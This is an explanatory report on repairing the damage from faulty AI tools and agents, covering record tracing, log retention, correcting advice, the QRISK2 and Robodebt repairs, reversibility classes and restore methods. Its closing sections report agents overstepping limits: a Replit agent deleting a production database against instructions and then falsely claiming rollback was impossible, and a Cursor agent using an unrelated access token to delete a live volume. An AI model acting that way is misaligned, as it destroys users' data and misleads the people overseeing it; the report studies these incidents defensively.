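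The best direct test of tracing in agents so far gave mixed results. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted wrong memories in 150 simulated tasks and used recorded links to find what had followed from them. They didn't count a step as affected merely because it came later, and they excluded any step that a sound source also supported. Their method produced a correct final answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for a language model that reviewed the whole record and decided what to fix.

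Another of their measurements matters more for finding affected records. They scored how well each method identified the claims affected by the bad memory, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed claims and false alarms. The language model scored 0.95 and the tracing method 0.57. On a second set of 50 tasks, the language model scored 0.37 and tracing 0.67. Every method was also given the wrong memories, which Birch would have to find for itself. So neither approach is reliable enough to replace the sample. A deployer could run both and have a person check the records on which they disagree.

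There is no accepted standard for choosing between products that find affected records. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no common scheme for what to record when an agent runs. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs links from ordinary logs, notes that the field lacks test cases with known correct answers. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, states that ordinary tools mostly can't show what a bad component has affected, and that doing so takes structured records and a graph that traces each item to its sources. A deployer can test a product by planting one wrong invoice in a copy of its system and counting how many of the consequences the product finds.

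### How long to keep the logs

Tracing works only while the logs exist. Kim and colleagues use the term recovery "horizon" for the period the logs cover. Retro couldn't undo an intrusion once it had deleted the logs from when the intrusion happened. They estimated that a 2-terabyte disk, which then cost about $100, would hold a year of logs from a website that produced 4 gigabytes a day.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended use. This wording lets most providers choose which fields to log, so a system could comply without storing a record's prior state. *Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and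 for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. These requirements, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

Six months may be too short a time to keep the logs. If an auditor finds in March that the agent made a wrong payment the previous April, the log will have been gone for five months. Birch should work out how long its slowest check takes to reveal a fault and keep the logs somewhat longer than that. With a yearly audit, 15 months would be reasonable.

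Keeping a full log can conflict with privacy law. EU data-protection law lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Invoices and emails contain names, addresses and bank details, and a full log duplicates them. The log also shows how fast each clerk works and how often they disagree with the tool. If managers use it to rank clerks, some clerks will stop overriding the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who may read the log and for what purpose, and managing how long each part is kept.

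Birch can reduce the conflict by not storing the invoices twice. Tax law usually requires it to keep them for years, so the log needs only a reference to the archived file and a *fingerprint*. This is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. Retro saved space this way. Birch can use the fingerprint to prove that the archived invoice is the one the agent read, but can't rebuild the invoice from it, so the archive must last at least as long as the log. After 15 months, Birch could delete the prompts, emails and clerks' names and keep the time, version, record identifier and fingerprint. It could still find and rerun the invoices that a faulty version had handled, but would no longer know who to ask about them.

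Whoever stops the tool should also suspend automatic log deletion. Otherwise, a nightly clean-up may delete the oldest logs while staff are still working out when the fault began.

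## Withdrawing and correcting wrong advice

After the search, Alder has a list of 180 wrong suggestions. Deleting them would take a minute but fix almost nothing, because the clerks have already read them, copied them into other files and acted on them.

Alder has to repair the decisions that people based on the advice, which takes six steps.

1. Withdraw the suggestions so that nobody else relies on them. Alder did this when it stopped the tool and replaced each amount with a notice.
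2. Mark the stored copies as wrong. Spreadsheets and reports should keep the old figure beside the right amount, the date and the reason. Otherwise, an auditor who finds the $90,000 next year will have no explanation for it.
3. Identify who relied on each suggestion, using the log and the clerks' own answers.
4. Send those people a correction that includes instructions.
5. Reopen the decisions. Someone works out each amount again from the invoice and decides what should happen now.
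6. Remedy the harm, for instance by paying the British supplier the missing $3,000 and any late fee.

The fourth step is easy to do badly. A clerk who reads "Version 14 had a currency fault, please be vigilant" can't tell whether the fault affected their work. A better message would be: "On Tuesday you accepted $90,000 for this invoice. The right amount is $5,000. Please hold any further payment to the supplier, and tell the accounts manager by noon where else you used the figure." Alder must also write to people who never opened the tool, such as a manager whose budget includes the $90,000.

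### Which decisions to reopen first

Of the 180 wrong suggestions, clerks corrected 60 and accepted 120, so Alder reopens those 120 decisions. At 15 minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, or about two days for two clerks. Some suppliers and payments can't wait two days, so the order of review matters. Here are four of the 120, with the Canadian dollar at 73 US cents.

| Invoice | Suggested and right amounts | Where it stands | Order |
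|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 pesos | $36,000, should be $2,000 | The payment leaves at five o'clock today | First, because Alder can still prevent the overpayment |
| 90,000 pesos | $90,000, should be $5,000 | Paid on Tuesday | Second, because the supplier may spend the money |
| £10,000 | $10,000, should be $13,000 | Underpaid, with a late fee from Friday | Third, but before Friday |
| 2,000 Canadian dollars | $2,000, should be $1,460 | Paid last week | Last |

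It is better to order corrections by what another day's delay would cost than by the size of the error or the deadline alone. Payments that haven't gone out usually come first, since correcting them costs almost nothing. Sorting by size would put the $90,000 invoice first and might let the $36,000 payment go out, while sorting by deadline alone would put the late fee ahead of the missing $85,000.

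The 60 suggestions that clerks corrected don't need a full review. Alder only has to ask those clerks whether they used the wrong figure anywhere else.

If Alder didn't log acceptance, it knows that 180 suggestions were wrong but not which 120 the clerks accepted. Reopening all 180 would take 45 hours. Comparing them with the ledger first saves most of the time Alder would spend reopening suggestions the clerks rejected. Suppose 105 entries match the wrong suggestion exactly, 55 show the right amount, and 20 match neither. Alder can then reopen only the 105 matches and the 20 unclear entries, which takes about 31 hours.

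The comparison can't recover the clerks' names, though. Without the names, Alder has to send all 20 clerks a list of 180 invoices, most of which each clerk has never seen, and hope they read it.

### Whether a correction removes the influence

The clerk who paid the $90,000 may read the correction, believe it, and still think of the supplier as expensive. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, in which retracted information still affects people's judgments. One explanation is that people build a mental picture of a situation and update it only partly when they hear a retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this explanation with 435 people, who read an invented news report and a retraction from sources of high or low credibility.

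Retracted statements don't always continue to affect people's opinions. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man called John. One was damaging, for example that he had had an affair with his best friend's wife. Some participants later read a retraction of it. Three such experiments gave mixed evidence that the retracted statement still affected people's opinion of John.

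Experiments with AI-generated material are closer to Alder's case. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compared warning people about the source beforehand with correcting the content afterwards. Its second experiment had about 620 participants in six groups. Correcting the content reduced reliance on the misinformation, with or without the earlier warning, though some of the influence may have remained. The warning alone had no detectable effect, although the statistical evidence for the absence of an effect was weak. This suggests that Alder would still need to send corrections even with a permanent banner saying "AI can make mistakes".

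A warning may also help keep people from repeating a tool's error after they stop using it. In 2023, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reported three experiments in which people did a classification task with help from an AI system that made a systematic error. They kept making the error after the help ended, even with new items. At Alder, clerks who have watched version 14 treat pesos as dollars for a week could do the same by hand. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* ran a similar test and found that people who received a warning copied the error less when they later worked alone. In that paper's third experiment, however, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while they could still see them. This is another reason for Alder to hide the old suggestions, and its warning should tell clerks what to check, in this case the currency.

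The correction should also include the right answer. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when they received explicit feedback on the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A clerk who never learns which of their nine invoices were wrong will probably trust the next version of the tool as much as the last one.

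Who sends the correction may also matter. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, a study of more than 1,000 participants, found that people endorsed less of the misinformation when corrections came from a more accurate AI fact-checker, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.15). It would still be unwise to have the invoice tool announce its own mistakes a day after it failed if the financial controller could sign the message instead.

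Most of these experiments used made-up stories or tasks that participants had no stake in. Alder's clerks can check the currency on the invoice, so a correction may work better on their beliefs about the amount than it did on the participants' beliefs. It may work less well on the impressions the amount created, because the clerks can't check those against a document.

### Whether the reviewer should see the old answer

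A reviewer who reopens a decision has to work out the amount again, and may not do so independently if the old figure of $90,000 is on the screen. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who saw AI summaries alongside information from other users. The summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful, and were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way. A reviewer's assurance that they ignored the old figure is therefore weak evidence that they did.

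Seeing an answer also makes people less willing to admit doubt. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% without AI advice to 1% with it. When participants could earn money for accuracy, the share fell from 39% to 7%. It fell even when the advice was wrong. For a reviewer, "I can't tell from this invoice" is often the most useful answer, because it leads to a call to the supplier.

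Some companies will want a language model to do the review. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested how easily advice changes a model's answer to a borderline question. When the model's own wrong answer was still in the conversation, a note giving the right answer corrected it 23.3% of the time, and a note that also gave the reasons corrected it 71.4% of the time. When the earlier answer was right, a wrong note without reasons changed only 1.9% of correct answers, compared with 27.6% when the model had no earlier answer in view. Seeing an earlier answer makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether the advice is right or wrong. This is a drawback when a review is needed because the earlier answer is probably wrong, so Alder should start a fresh conversation that contains only the invoice.

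None of these three studies tested people reopening an old decision at work, so the advice for Alder is an inference, but it takes little effort to follow. The reviewer reads the invoice, writes down the amount and only then opens the old suggestion. The clerk who accepted the suggestion should explain where the figure went, but a different clerk should recalculate it.

This won't work for every decision. If a manager dropped the Mexican supplier because it seemed expensive, nobody can review that choice without knowing about the $90,000. Before reading the manager's reasons, the reviewer can at least write down what they would have decided given the correct amount.

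### The QRISK2 heart-risk calculator

The 2016 fault in QRISK2 shows what these steps involve when the people affected are patients. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, using a statistical formula based on patient data rather than generative AI. Doctors used its estimates as advice when deciding whether to offer treatment such as statins, which lower cholesterol.

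The software company TPP had built the QRisk2 calculator into SystmOne, its records system for family doctors. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that some medical codes were missing from TPP's version and others were mistranslated between two coding schemes. As a result, the calculator could produce a wrong score when it filled itself in from a patient's record. The score was right if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details.

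TPP discovered the fault in April 2016, but scores going back to 2009 could have been wrong. It disabled the calculator while it investigated. According to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*, doctors who tried to use it saw a message saying that it was "disabled until further notice" and directing them to an online version, which worked correctly, so they could still assess patients.

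By June, TPP had repaired the calculator and counted between 260,000 and 270,000 affected patients in about 2,600 practices. In a letter from NHS England to practices, *In full* (2016), Geddes told doctors that an average practice might have to review up to about 100 patients. TPP recalculated the scores, and reports in SystmOne sorted the patients into four groups. The thresholds came from national guidelines, under which doctors offered statins to patients with a risk above 20% until 2014 and above 10% afterwards.

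| Priority | Treatment at the time | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or any score if the patient has a condition that calls for a statin |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | Between 10% and 20% |
| 3 | On a statin | 10% or more | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or more |

The groups depend on whether the error could have changed a decision, not on the size of the error. A patient whose score rose from 9% to 11% needed a review because the score had crossed a threshold, but a patient on a statin whose score rose from 22% to 30% did not, because the doctor would have offered the statin either way. Alder can use the same test for later decisions, such as whether a manager would have delayed a purchase with the right figure.

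Practices had to tell patients about any clinically significant error, how it had happened and what it meant for their care. Many patients needed only a phone call or a check of their records, and the letter included templates for those who had to come in. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, told patients to keep taking their prescribed medicines in the meantime. This was sensible, since a patient told only that "your score was wrong" might have stopped taking a drug they needed.

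Patients who had moved to a practice with different software were harder to reach. The national health data body, HSCIC, traced them and sent their new doctors each patient's NHS number, old score and new score.

The new scores used patients' latest data, so a rise could come from the fault, several years of ageing or a new illness. The latest data was right for deciding on current treatment, but it couldn't show what a patient's score should have been in 2012. For some patients on statins, nobody could work out the score they would have had without treatment, because the statin had already lowered their cholesterol. Geddes's letter advised doctors to say so openly. Patients could stay on the drug, or try stopping it and have a new score every year.

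The reviews took far longer than the software repair. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) set up a TPP-funded scheme that ran from February to October 2017 and paid practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed. If every practice had claimed for every patient, the total would have been about £1.7 million. Practices had to submit their claims by 31 May. By 31 October, 18 months after TPP found the fault, they had to sign a declaration that they had contacted every patient they had identified and started any necessary treatment, or risk having to repay the money.

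The declaration gave practices a reason to finish, and it recorded how many patients they had reviewed and how many needed a consultation, but not whether anyone had been harmed. The MHRA considered the overall risk low, and TPP said that most errors were too small to change treatment. Neither said how many people had a heart attack after receiving a score that was too low. Such a figure would be hard to produce because statins lower the risk of a heart attack without removing it, so no doctor can say which attacks a correct score would have prevented.

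### When silence counts as acceptance

A doctor decided what to do about each QRISK2 score, whereas Alder's five o'clock setting lets suggestions post without anyone reviewing them. Suppose the setting was on, and clerks clicked on 70 of the 120 suggestions marked "accepted" while the other 50 posted automatically.

No clerk chose to post those 50 entries, so Alder should treat them as the tool's own actions, correct the ledger, and contact the people who used it after the entries were posted.

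Alder can learn from the log whether clerks leave amounts unaltered because they are too busy to check them. If clerks alter 25% of the suggested amounts for foreign invoices on quiet days but only 5% at the end of the month, with the same version of the tool and similar invoices, then they are leaving many month-end amounts unaltered because of their workload. A safer setting would let unread suggestions expire instead of posting them automatically. Some suppliers would then be paid late, so Alder might keep automatic posting for small invoices in dollars and require a click for everything else.

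Australia's government used a similar default on a national scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records, spread evenly across fortnights. Someone who was unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earned $2,000 a fortnight for another 13 would have earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would make it look as if they had hidden $1,000 in every fortnight that they were out of work.

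This was simple division and involved no AI. The harm came from how the government used it. Before Robodebt, according to the national ombudsman's investigation, *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), staff looked into about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases a year, could ask employers for information, and used averaging only as a last resort. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or replied only in part, the government used averaging to fill the gap and treated the result as a debt. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up owing money. The government then took repayments from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

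No repair procedure helps while the people in charge refuse to stop, as happened with Robodebt. The calculation did what its designers intended, unlike the accidental fault in version 14, but the government had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaging alone. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, found that the government carried on despite legal advice and many tribunal decisions against the method.

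### How Australia repaired Robodebt

The repair began in November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. Services Australia, the agency in charge, then had to find the debts that had relied on averaging. Its records did not mark these debts, so staff checked each one by hand, starting with people whose records showed long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, a likely sign of averaging. By August 2020 they had found 525,648 such debts, about 70% of all those raised under the programme.

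While it searched, the agency went on collecting each debt until somebody classified it. It said its system couldn't easily freeze these debts without also freezing others that the same person owed. Manthorpe concluded that the agency should have been able to pause them all at once, because briefly pausing a valid debt does much less harm than collecting an unlawful one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later recommended that staff stop recovering a debt while anyone is reviewing or disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Alder can apply this to its own suppliers by waiting until a person has checked the invoice before demanding an overpayment back.

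For six months, the agency posted only a short notice on its website and sent nobody a personal explanation. Some people went on paying because they had set up transfers that only they could cancel. In September 2020, the agency identified 5,833 people who were still paying towards averaged debts in this way. The debts also stopped people from getting an advance on their benefits. Services Australia eventually prioritised these people's refunds.

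The agency also kept collecting from people recorded as having "agreed" to the averaged figure. Manthorpe doubted that this agreement meant much. A person might have confirmed that the annual total was right without realising the agency would spread it evenly over the year, or might have agreed for fear of a penalty. The government later refunded these debts too. A click on "accept" at Alder has the same weakness if the screen doesn't show the currency.

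In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund what people had paid, and the agency reduced the outstanding debts to zero. According to Beach's judgment, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay the full amount, according to a timeline by The Conversation. Most refunds went out between July and November 2020. Services Australia's *Robodebt refunds*, last updated in January 2025, says that a very small number of former recipients are still owed money because the agency lacks their current address or bank details.

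Refunds didn't compensate people for the other harm the debts had caused. A first court settlement paid out about $112 million in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new documents, a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026, added as much as $475 million. Together, the settlements equal about 78 cents for every dollar the government had collected, before deducting a $35 million commission for the company that helped fund the legal action.

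Under the second settlement, people can choose a fixed payment. The amount is $1,000 or $1,750, depending on whether the government took money from them and whether it owed them some back after recalculating the debt. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which pays up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government abandoned the method (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

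Some of the harm cannot be repaired. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's finding that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The judgment refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement includes a category for people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, and it can pay a dead person's estate for the funeral. Beach wrote that no amount of money could be adequate for the suffering the scheme had caused.

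## Restoring the state that existed before an agent acted

Birch's agent itself changed the records, so Birch can try to return each one to its *prior state*, its content just before the agent acted. Suppose every ledger entry starts as an estimate from the purchase order. The estimate for the Mexican supplier was $5,000, and the agent replaced it with $90,000.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly.

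- Birch recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the agent acted.
- The person making the repair already has the right to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The ledger entry can meet all three conditions, but the email announcing the payment can't, because the supplier has read it. A log of old amounts meets the first condition but not necessarily the second. For example, if Birch closed its books on Tuesday night and only the controller may reopen them, a clerk who can see the old $5,000 in the log still can't enter it.

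The third condition mentions only outsiders, but a similar problem arises when colleagues act on wrong data. If the treasurer saw the inflated total and put off buying a van, restoring the ledger won't reverse that decision.

### Reversibility classes and approval

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort an agent's possible actions into five classes before the agent takes them. The examples here are from Birch.

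| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading an invoice | The agent may act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved prior state | Changing a ledger entry after saving the old content | The agent may act, then tells someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost | Booking a courier that Birch can cancel for $10 | The agent asks, or stays within an approved budget |
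| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can log in to the ledger | The agent asks every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Emailing a supplier | The agent never acts alone |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. Paying a supplier is at least R3, because Birch can't get the money back without help from the supplier or the bank.

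The class can also depend on the details of a request. The same database tool might only read records with one command and delete them with another. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested asks a person to approve anything in R2 to R4, and leaves R0 and R1 to the company's existing permissions. It treats unrecognised actions as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by having its system save the prior state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. Saving the prior state can't lower the class of a payment or an email to an outsider.

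*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes. The two papers classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the reader can't unlearn the contents. Using the stricter class to decide whether an email needs approval is safer if the email contains bank details, but seems excessive for a routine payment notice.

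The classes measure only how hard recovery is. A $50 payment and a $90,000 payment have the same class, although Birch can afford to lose the first. Birch's agent also makes a payment and sends an email for every invoice, so the strict rule would require approval for all 4,000 invoices in the backlog. At one minute each, that would take 67 hours, and a clerk who approves 4,000 requests will soon stop reading them. Birch could instead authorise in advance any payment within 5% of the purchase order, and require approval for the rest. The scheme allows this because its ban on agents acting alone doesn't cover R4 actions that a company has explicitly authorised.

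Waghmare and Sufi calculated how often their software would have interrupted 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. It would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times, so the software's way of classifying actions did not reduce interruptions. In runs with planted malicious instructions, the software caught all 29 harmful actions the researchers could identify, while the simple rule caught 18. But all 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a way to leak data, and they disappeared when the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading.

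### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi also published a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. In the registry, 333 tools are in R0 and only 31 are in R1. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and assigned a class to 148. His class matched the registry's in 75 cases (50.7%), was higher in 67 and was lower in six. He agreed with the registry on 28 of the 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of the 34 labelled R4, but on only one of the 31 labelled R1. He thought the actions of the other 30 would be harder to undo than their labels indicated, often because an outsider might see the change or someone else would have to help.

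The 50.7% figure may make the registry look worse than it is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was greatest. If each class's match rate in the sample held across the whole registry, the overall rate would be about 74%. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because the ratings and the registry aren't independent. Sufi is one of the paper's authors, and an AI system proposed 139 of his ratings, which he approved in batches. AI also helped draft the registry.

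The paper states these limits. The software gave the expected class in all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules the software follows. The recovery experiments used small invented files and databases on local machines, with edits made one after another, so they don't show what happens when two people save at the same moment or whether the classes prevent harm in a working company. Birch can use the scheme as a list of questions to ask about each tool, and should test any claim of "restorable" on a copy of its own system.

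### Ways to keep an earlier state

A *version history* stores every earlier version of a record, usually with the time of each change and the person or program that made it. For the Mexican invoice, it would show $5,000, then $90,000. This is the easiest way to repair a single record, provided that the agent's account can't edit the history.

A *snapshot* is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It is one kind of *checkpoint*, a state saved so that someone can restore it. Railway, a cloud-hosting company, offers snapshots of its customers' databases and keeps daily ones for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If Birch makes its snapshot at midnight on Sunday, the copy has the clean estimates but lacks any orders entered between then and 09:00 on Monday, when the agent started work. If Birch discovers a fault three weeks late, the only copies left from before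 the fault will be weekly and monthly ones.

*Point-in-time recovery* avoids the gap between snapshots. The database keeps a full copy and a log of every change since. To return to 08:59 on Monday, the software loads the last full copy from before that time and repeats the logged changes up to 08:59. The recovery can be exact to the second, but it usually applies to the whole database, so Birch would lose the agent's 3,820 correct amounts along with the 180 wrong ones. It would also lose its entries for payments made since Monday, even though the bank had sent the money.

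*Soft deletion* hides a record and erases it only after a delay. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway now holds deleted storage for 48 hours. If an agent deletes something at half past five on a Friday, the delay ends at the same time on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Soft deletion also would not help with the $90,000 entry, because the agent overwrote the amount without deleting the record.

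An *inverse operation* is a second action that exactly cancels the first, such as deleting a file that the agent created. Accountants similarly use a reversing entry to cancel a wrong amount while leaving both entries visible to an auditor. But an undo command can cancel the wrong action. Waghmare and Sufi tested one in Git, a program that records successive versions of computer code. After an agent saved a version and a colleague saved another, the command to go back one version removed the colleague's version from the current history and left the agent's in place.

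Birch can combine these methods. It recovers Monday's ledger into a separate copy, reads the 180 old estimates there, and writes them one at a time into the live ledger without changing the payment entries. The invoice entry then returns to $5,000 while the payment entry remains $90,000, so the ledger correctly shows that the supplier owes Birch $85,000.

### Edits made after the mistake

While the fault went unnoticed, staff at Birch edited 35 of the 180 wrong entries. Some edits corrected the amount, and others added a note or moved the cost to a different department. Each edit is a *later write*, a legitimate change made to a record after the faulty action and before the repair. Writing the old estimate over all 180 entries would erase the staff's work on those 35.

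A *conditional restore* avoids this. For each entry, the repair program compares the live version with the logged version the agent left. If they match, it restores the prior state; otherwise, it leaves the entry alone and adds it to a list for a person to handle. At Birch, this repairs 145 entries automatically and leaves 35 for a clerk, who can deal with them in about three hours at five minutes each.

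The program must make the comparison and the write in a single database operation. Otherwise a clerk could save an edit between the two steps, and the program would overwrite it. The program should compare the entry's edit count as well as its content, since a clerk may have changed the entry and then changed it back for a good reason.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. For each, they used four versions of the file that differed only in their characters and line endings.

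| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old file | Restore only if nothing has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

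All four versions gave the same result in every case. Four near-identical files can't establish a success rate, but they show what each method does by design. The same pattern held in a small database, where a conditional update restored the old value if someone had since changed a different row, but changed nothing if someone had edited the same row.

Merging looks like the best of the three, but it can preserve a person's decision after removing the only reason for it. Birch could merge the separate fields of a ledger entry. If 20 of the 35 edits changed only the department, the program could restore the amounts in those entries, keep the new departments and leave 15 entries for a person. But a clerk may have moved the invoice from "office supplies" to "major equipment" because it was for $90,000, and a merge would change the amount back while keeping the new label. Birch should have a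 person read all 35 entries, though with 3,500 it would probably have to merge most of them and check a sample.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) proposes a more ambitious method, "rewind, repair, replay", and applies it to an email server. The server logs what its users do. After a fault, an operator returns the whole system to an earlier state, fixes the cause, and has the system repeat the users' logged actions. Birch would return its ledger to Monday morning, replace version 14 with version 13, and repeat every invoice and staff edit in order, with the bank and the mail system disconnected.

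With this method, totals and later entries come out right without anyone having to trace them. Like Retro, however, it needs detailed logs from before the fault, and some staff edits will no longer make sense when the system repeats them. If a clerk split the $90,000 into three instalments of $30,000, repeating that edit on a $5,000 invoice would create a new error. Brown and Patterson's system therefore tracked the differences that users would notice and tried to compensate for them, for example by explaining them. Someone would still have to handle Birch's 35 edited entries, so the conditional restore is the better choice for a fault of this size.

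Whichever method Birch uses, it has to check that the wrong amounts are gone and that the later work is still there. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also deleted the new row. At Birch, someone who didn't run the repair should compare the 145 restored entries with the old estimates and confirm that the repair changed no other entry. The restored amounts are only estimates, so staff then enter the correct figures they confirmed during the search.

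### The agent's memory and context

Birch also has to repair the agent's own state, and a product's undo button may restore only part of what changed. Replit's checkpoints include the agent's memory and the database, but a rollback doesn't change the database unless the user chooses to include it. Even then, it restores only the development database, used for building and testing. The production database, which serves real customers, needs a separate point-in-time recovery.

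Suppose the agent adds a currency column to a database on Tuesday and rewrites the program to fill it in. Rolling back to Monday with the default settings restores the earlier program and agent memory but leaves the column in the database. The agent may then add a second column or leave the existing one blank. If the user restores only the database, the agent will remember a column that no longer exists and write programs that fail.

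Birch should keep the agent off while repairing its memory, and should first save a copy of the memory because the notes may help explain other errors. Suppose the agent has saved 50 notes since Monday, eight of which wrongly state that a foreign supplier bills in dollars. Restoring Monday's memory would remove all 50, including a supplier's new address. Deleting only the eight would keep the address but might miss a note that depends on one of them, such as "this is our largest supplier, pay it first". A person can read 50 notes in under an hour, but if there were 50,000, Birch would do better to restore Monday's memory and accept losing the correct notes saved since then.

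Birch shouldn't restore Monday's list of unfinished tasks, because the bank has since paid many of the invoices on it. The engineer should build a new list from the repaired ledger, the frozen payment queue and the bank's records.

The agent's working context is easier to repair, since Birch only has to choose where to cut it off. Zhai and colleagues prove that, if going back further never takes less work, the cut that takes the least work is just before the earliest action that conflicts with what the user now wants and can't be exactly undone. In their simulated tasks, this rule produced results about as good as starting again, while wasting less than a tenth as many finished steps. But they studied users who change their minds halfway through a task. After a software fault, the steps before the first visible error may be wrong too. Each invoice is also a short task, so Birch loses little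 by restarting every unfinished one.

Software that runs a model may also save time by keeping a *cache* of the model's calculations on earlier text. If the software reuses that cache after someone has removed the text, the removed text can still influence the model. A well-designed cache prevents this by checking that the text is unchanged, but restarting with an empty cache is simpler than confirming that this check works.

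### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, spent several days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He repeatedly told it to change nothing for the time being. SaaStr recounts that the agent still deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the product used a single database for both testing and live data.

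The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. In both accounts, he got the data back, and his own post is the better evidence of how. SaaStr doesn't give a count of the recovered records.

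According to SaaStr, the agent gave the false answer because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that included database changes, so a person who looked it up would have had reason to try a rollback. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them. People should therefore get recovery information from the provider's documentation or staff and write it into the procedure beforehand.

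Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones, and the agent can now work only in development databases by default. The company also gave the agent access to the documentation.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage their bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post published the next day by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, on Railway. It searched for an access token, a digital key to Railway's systems, and found one in an unrelated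 file. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

Railway's ordinary backups were on the same volume, so PocketOS lost them too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, emails and records from Stripe, a payment company. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still charging them.

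Many reports described three months of lost data, relying on this post, which Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his later announcement of the recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, who say that the restoration took 30 minutes. That is the time from when the two men made contact, by which point PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

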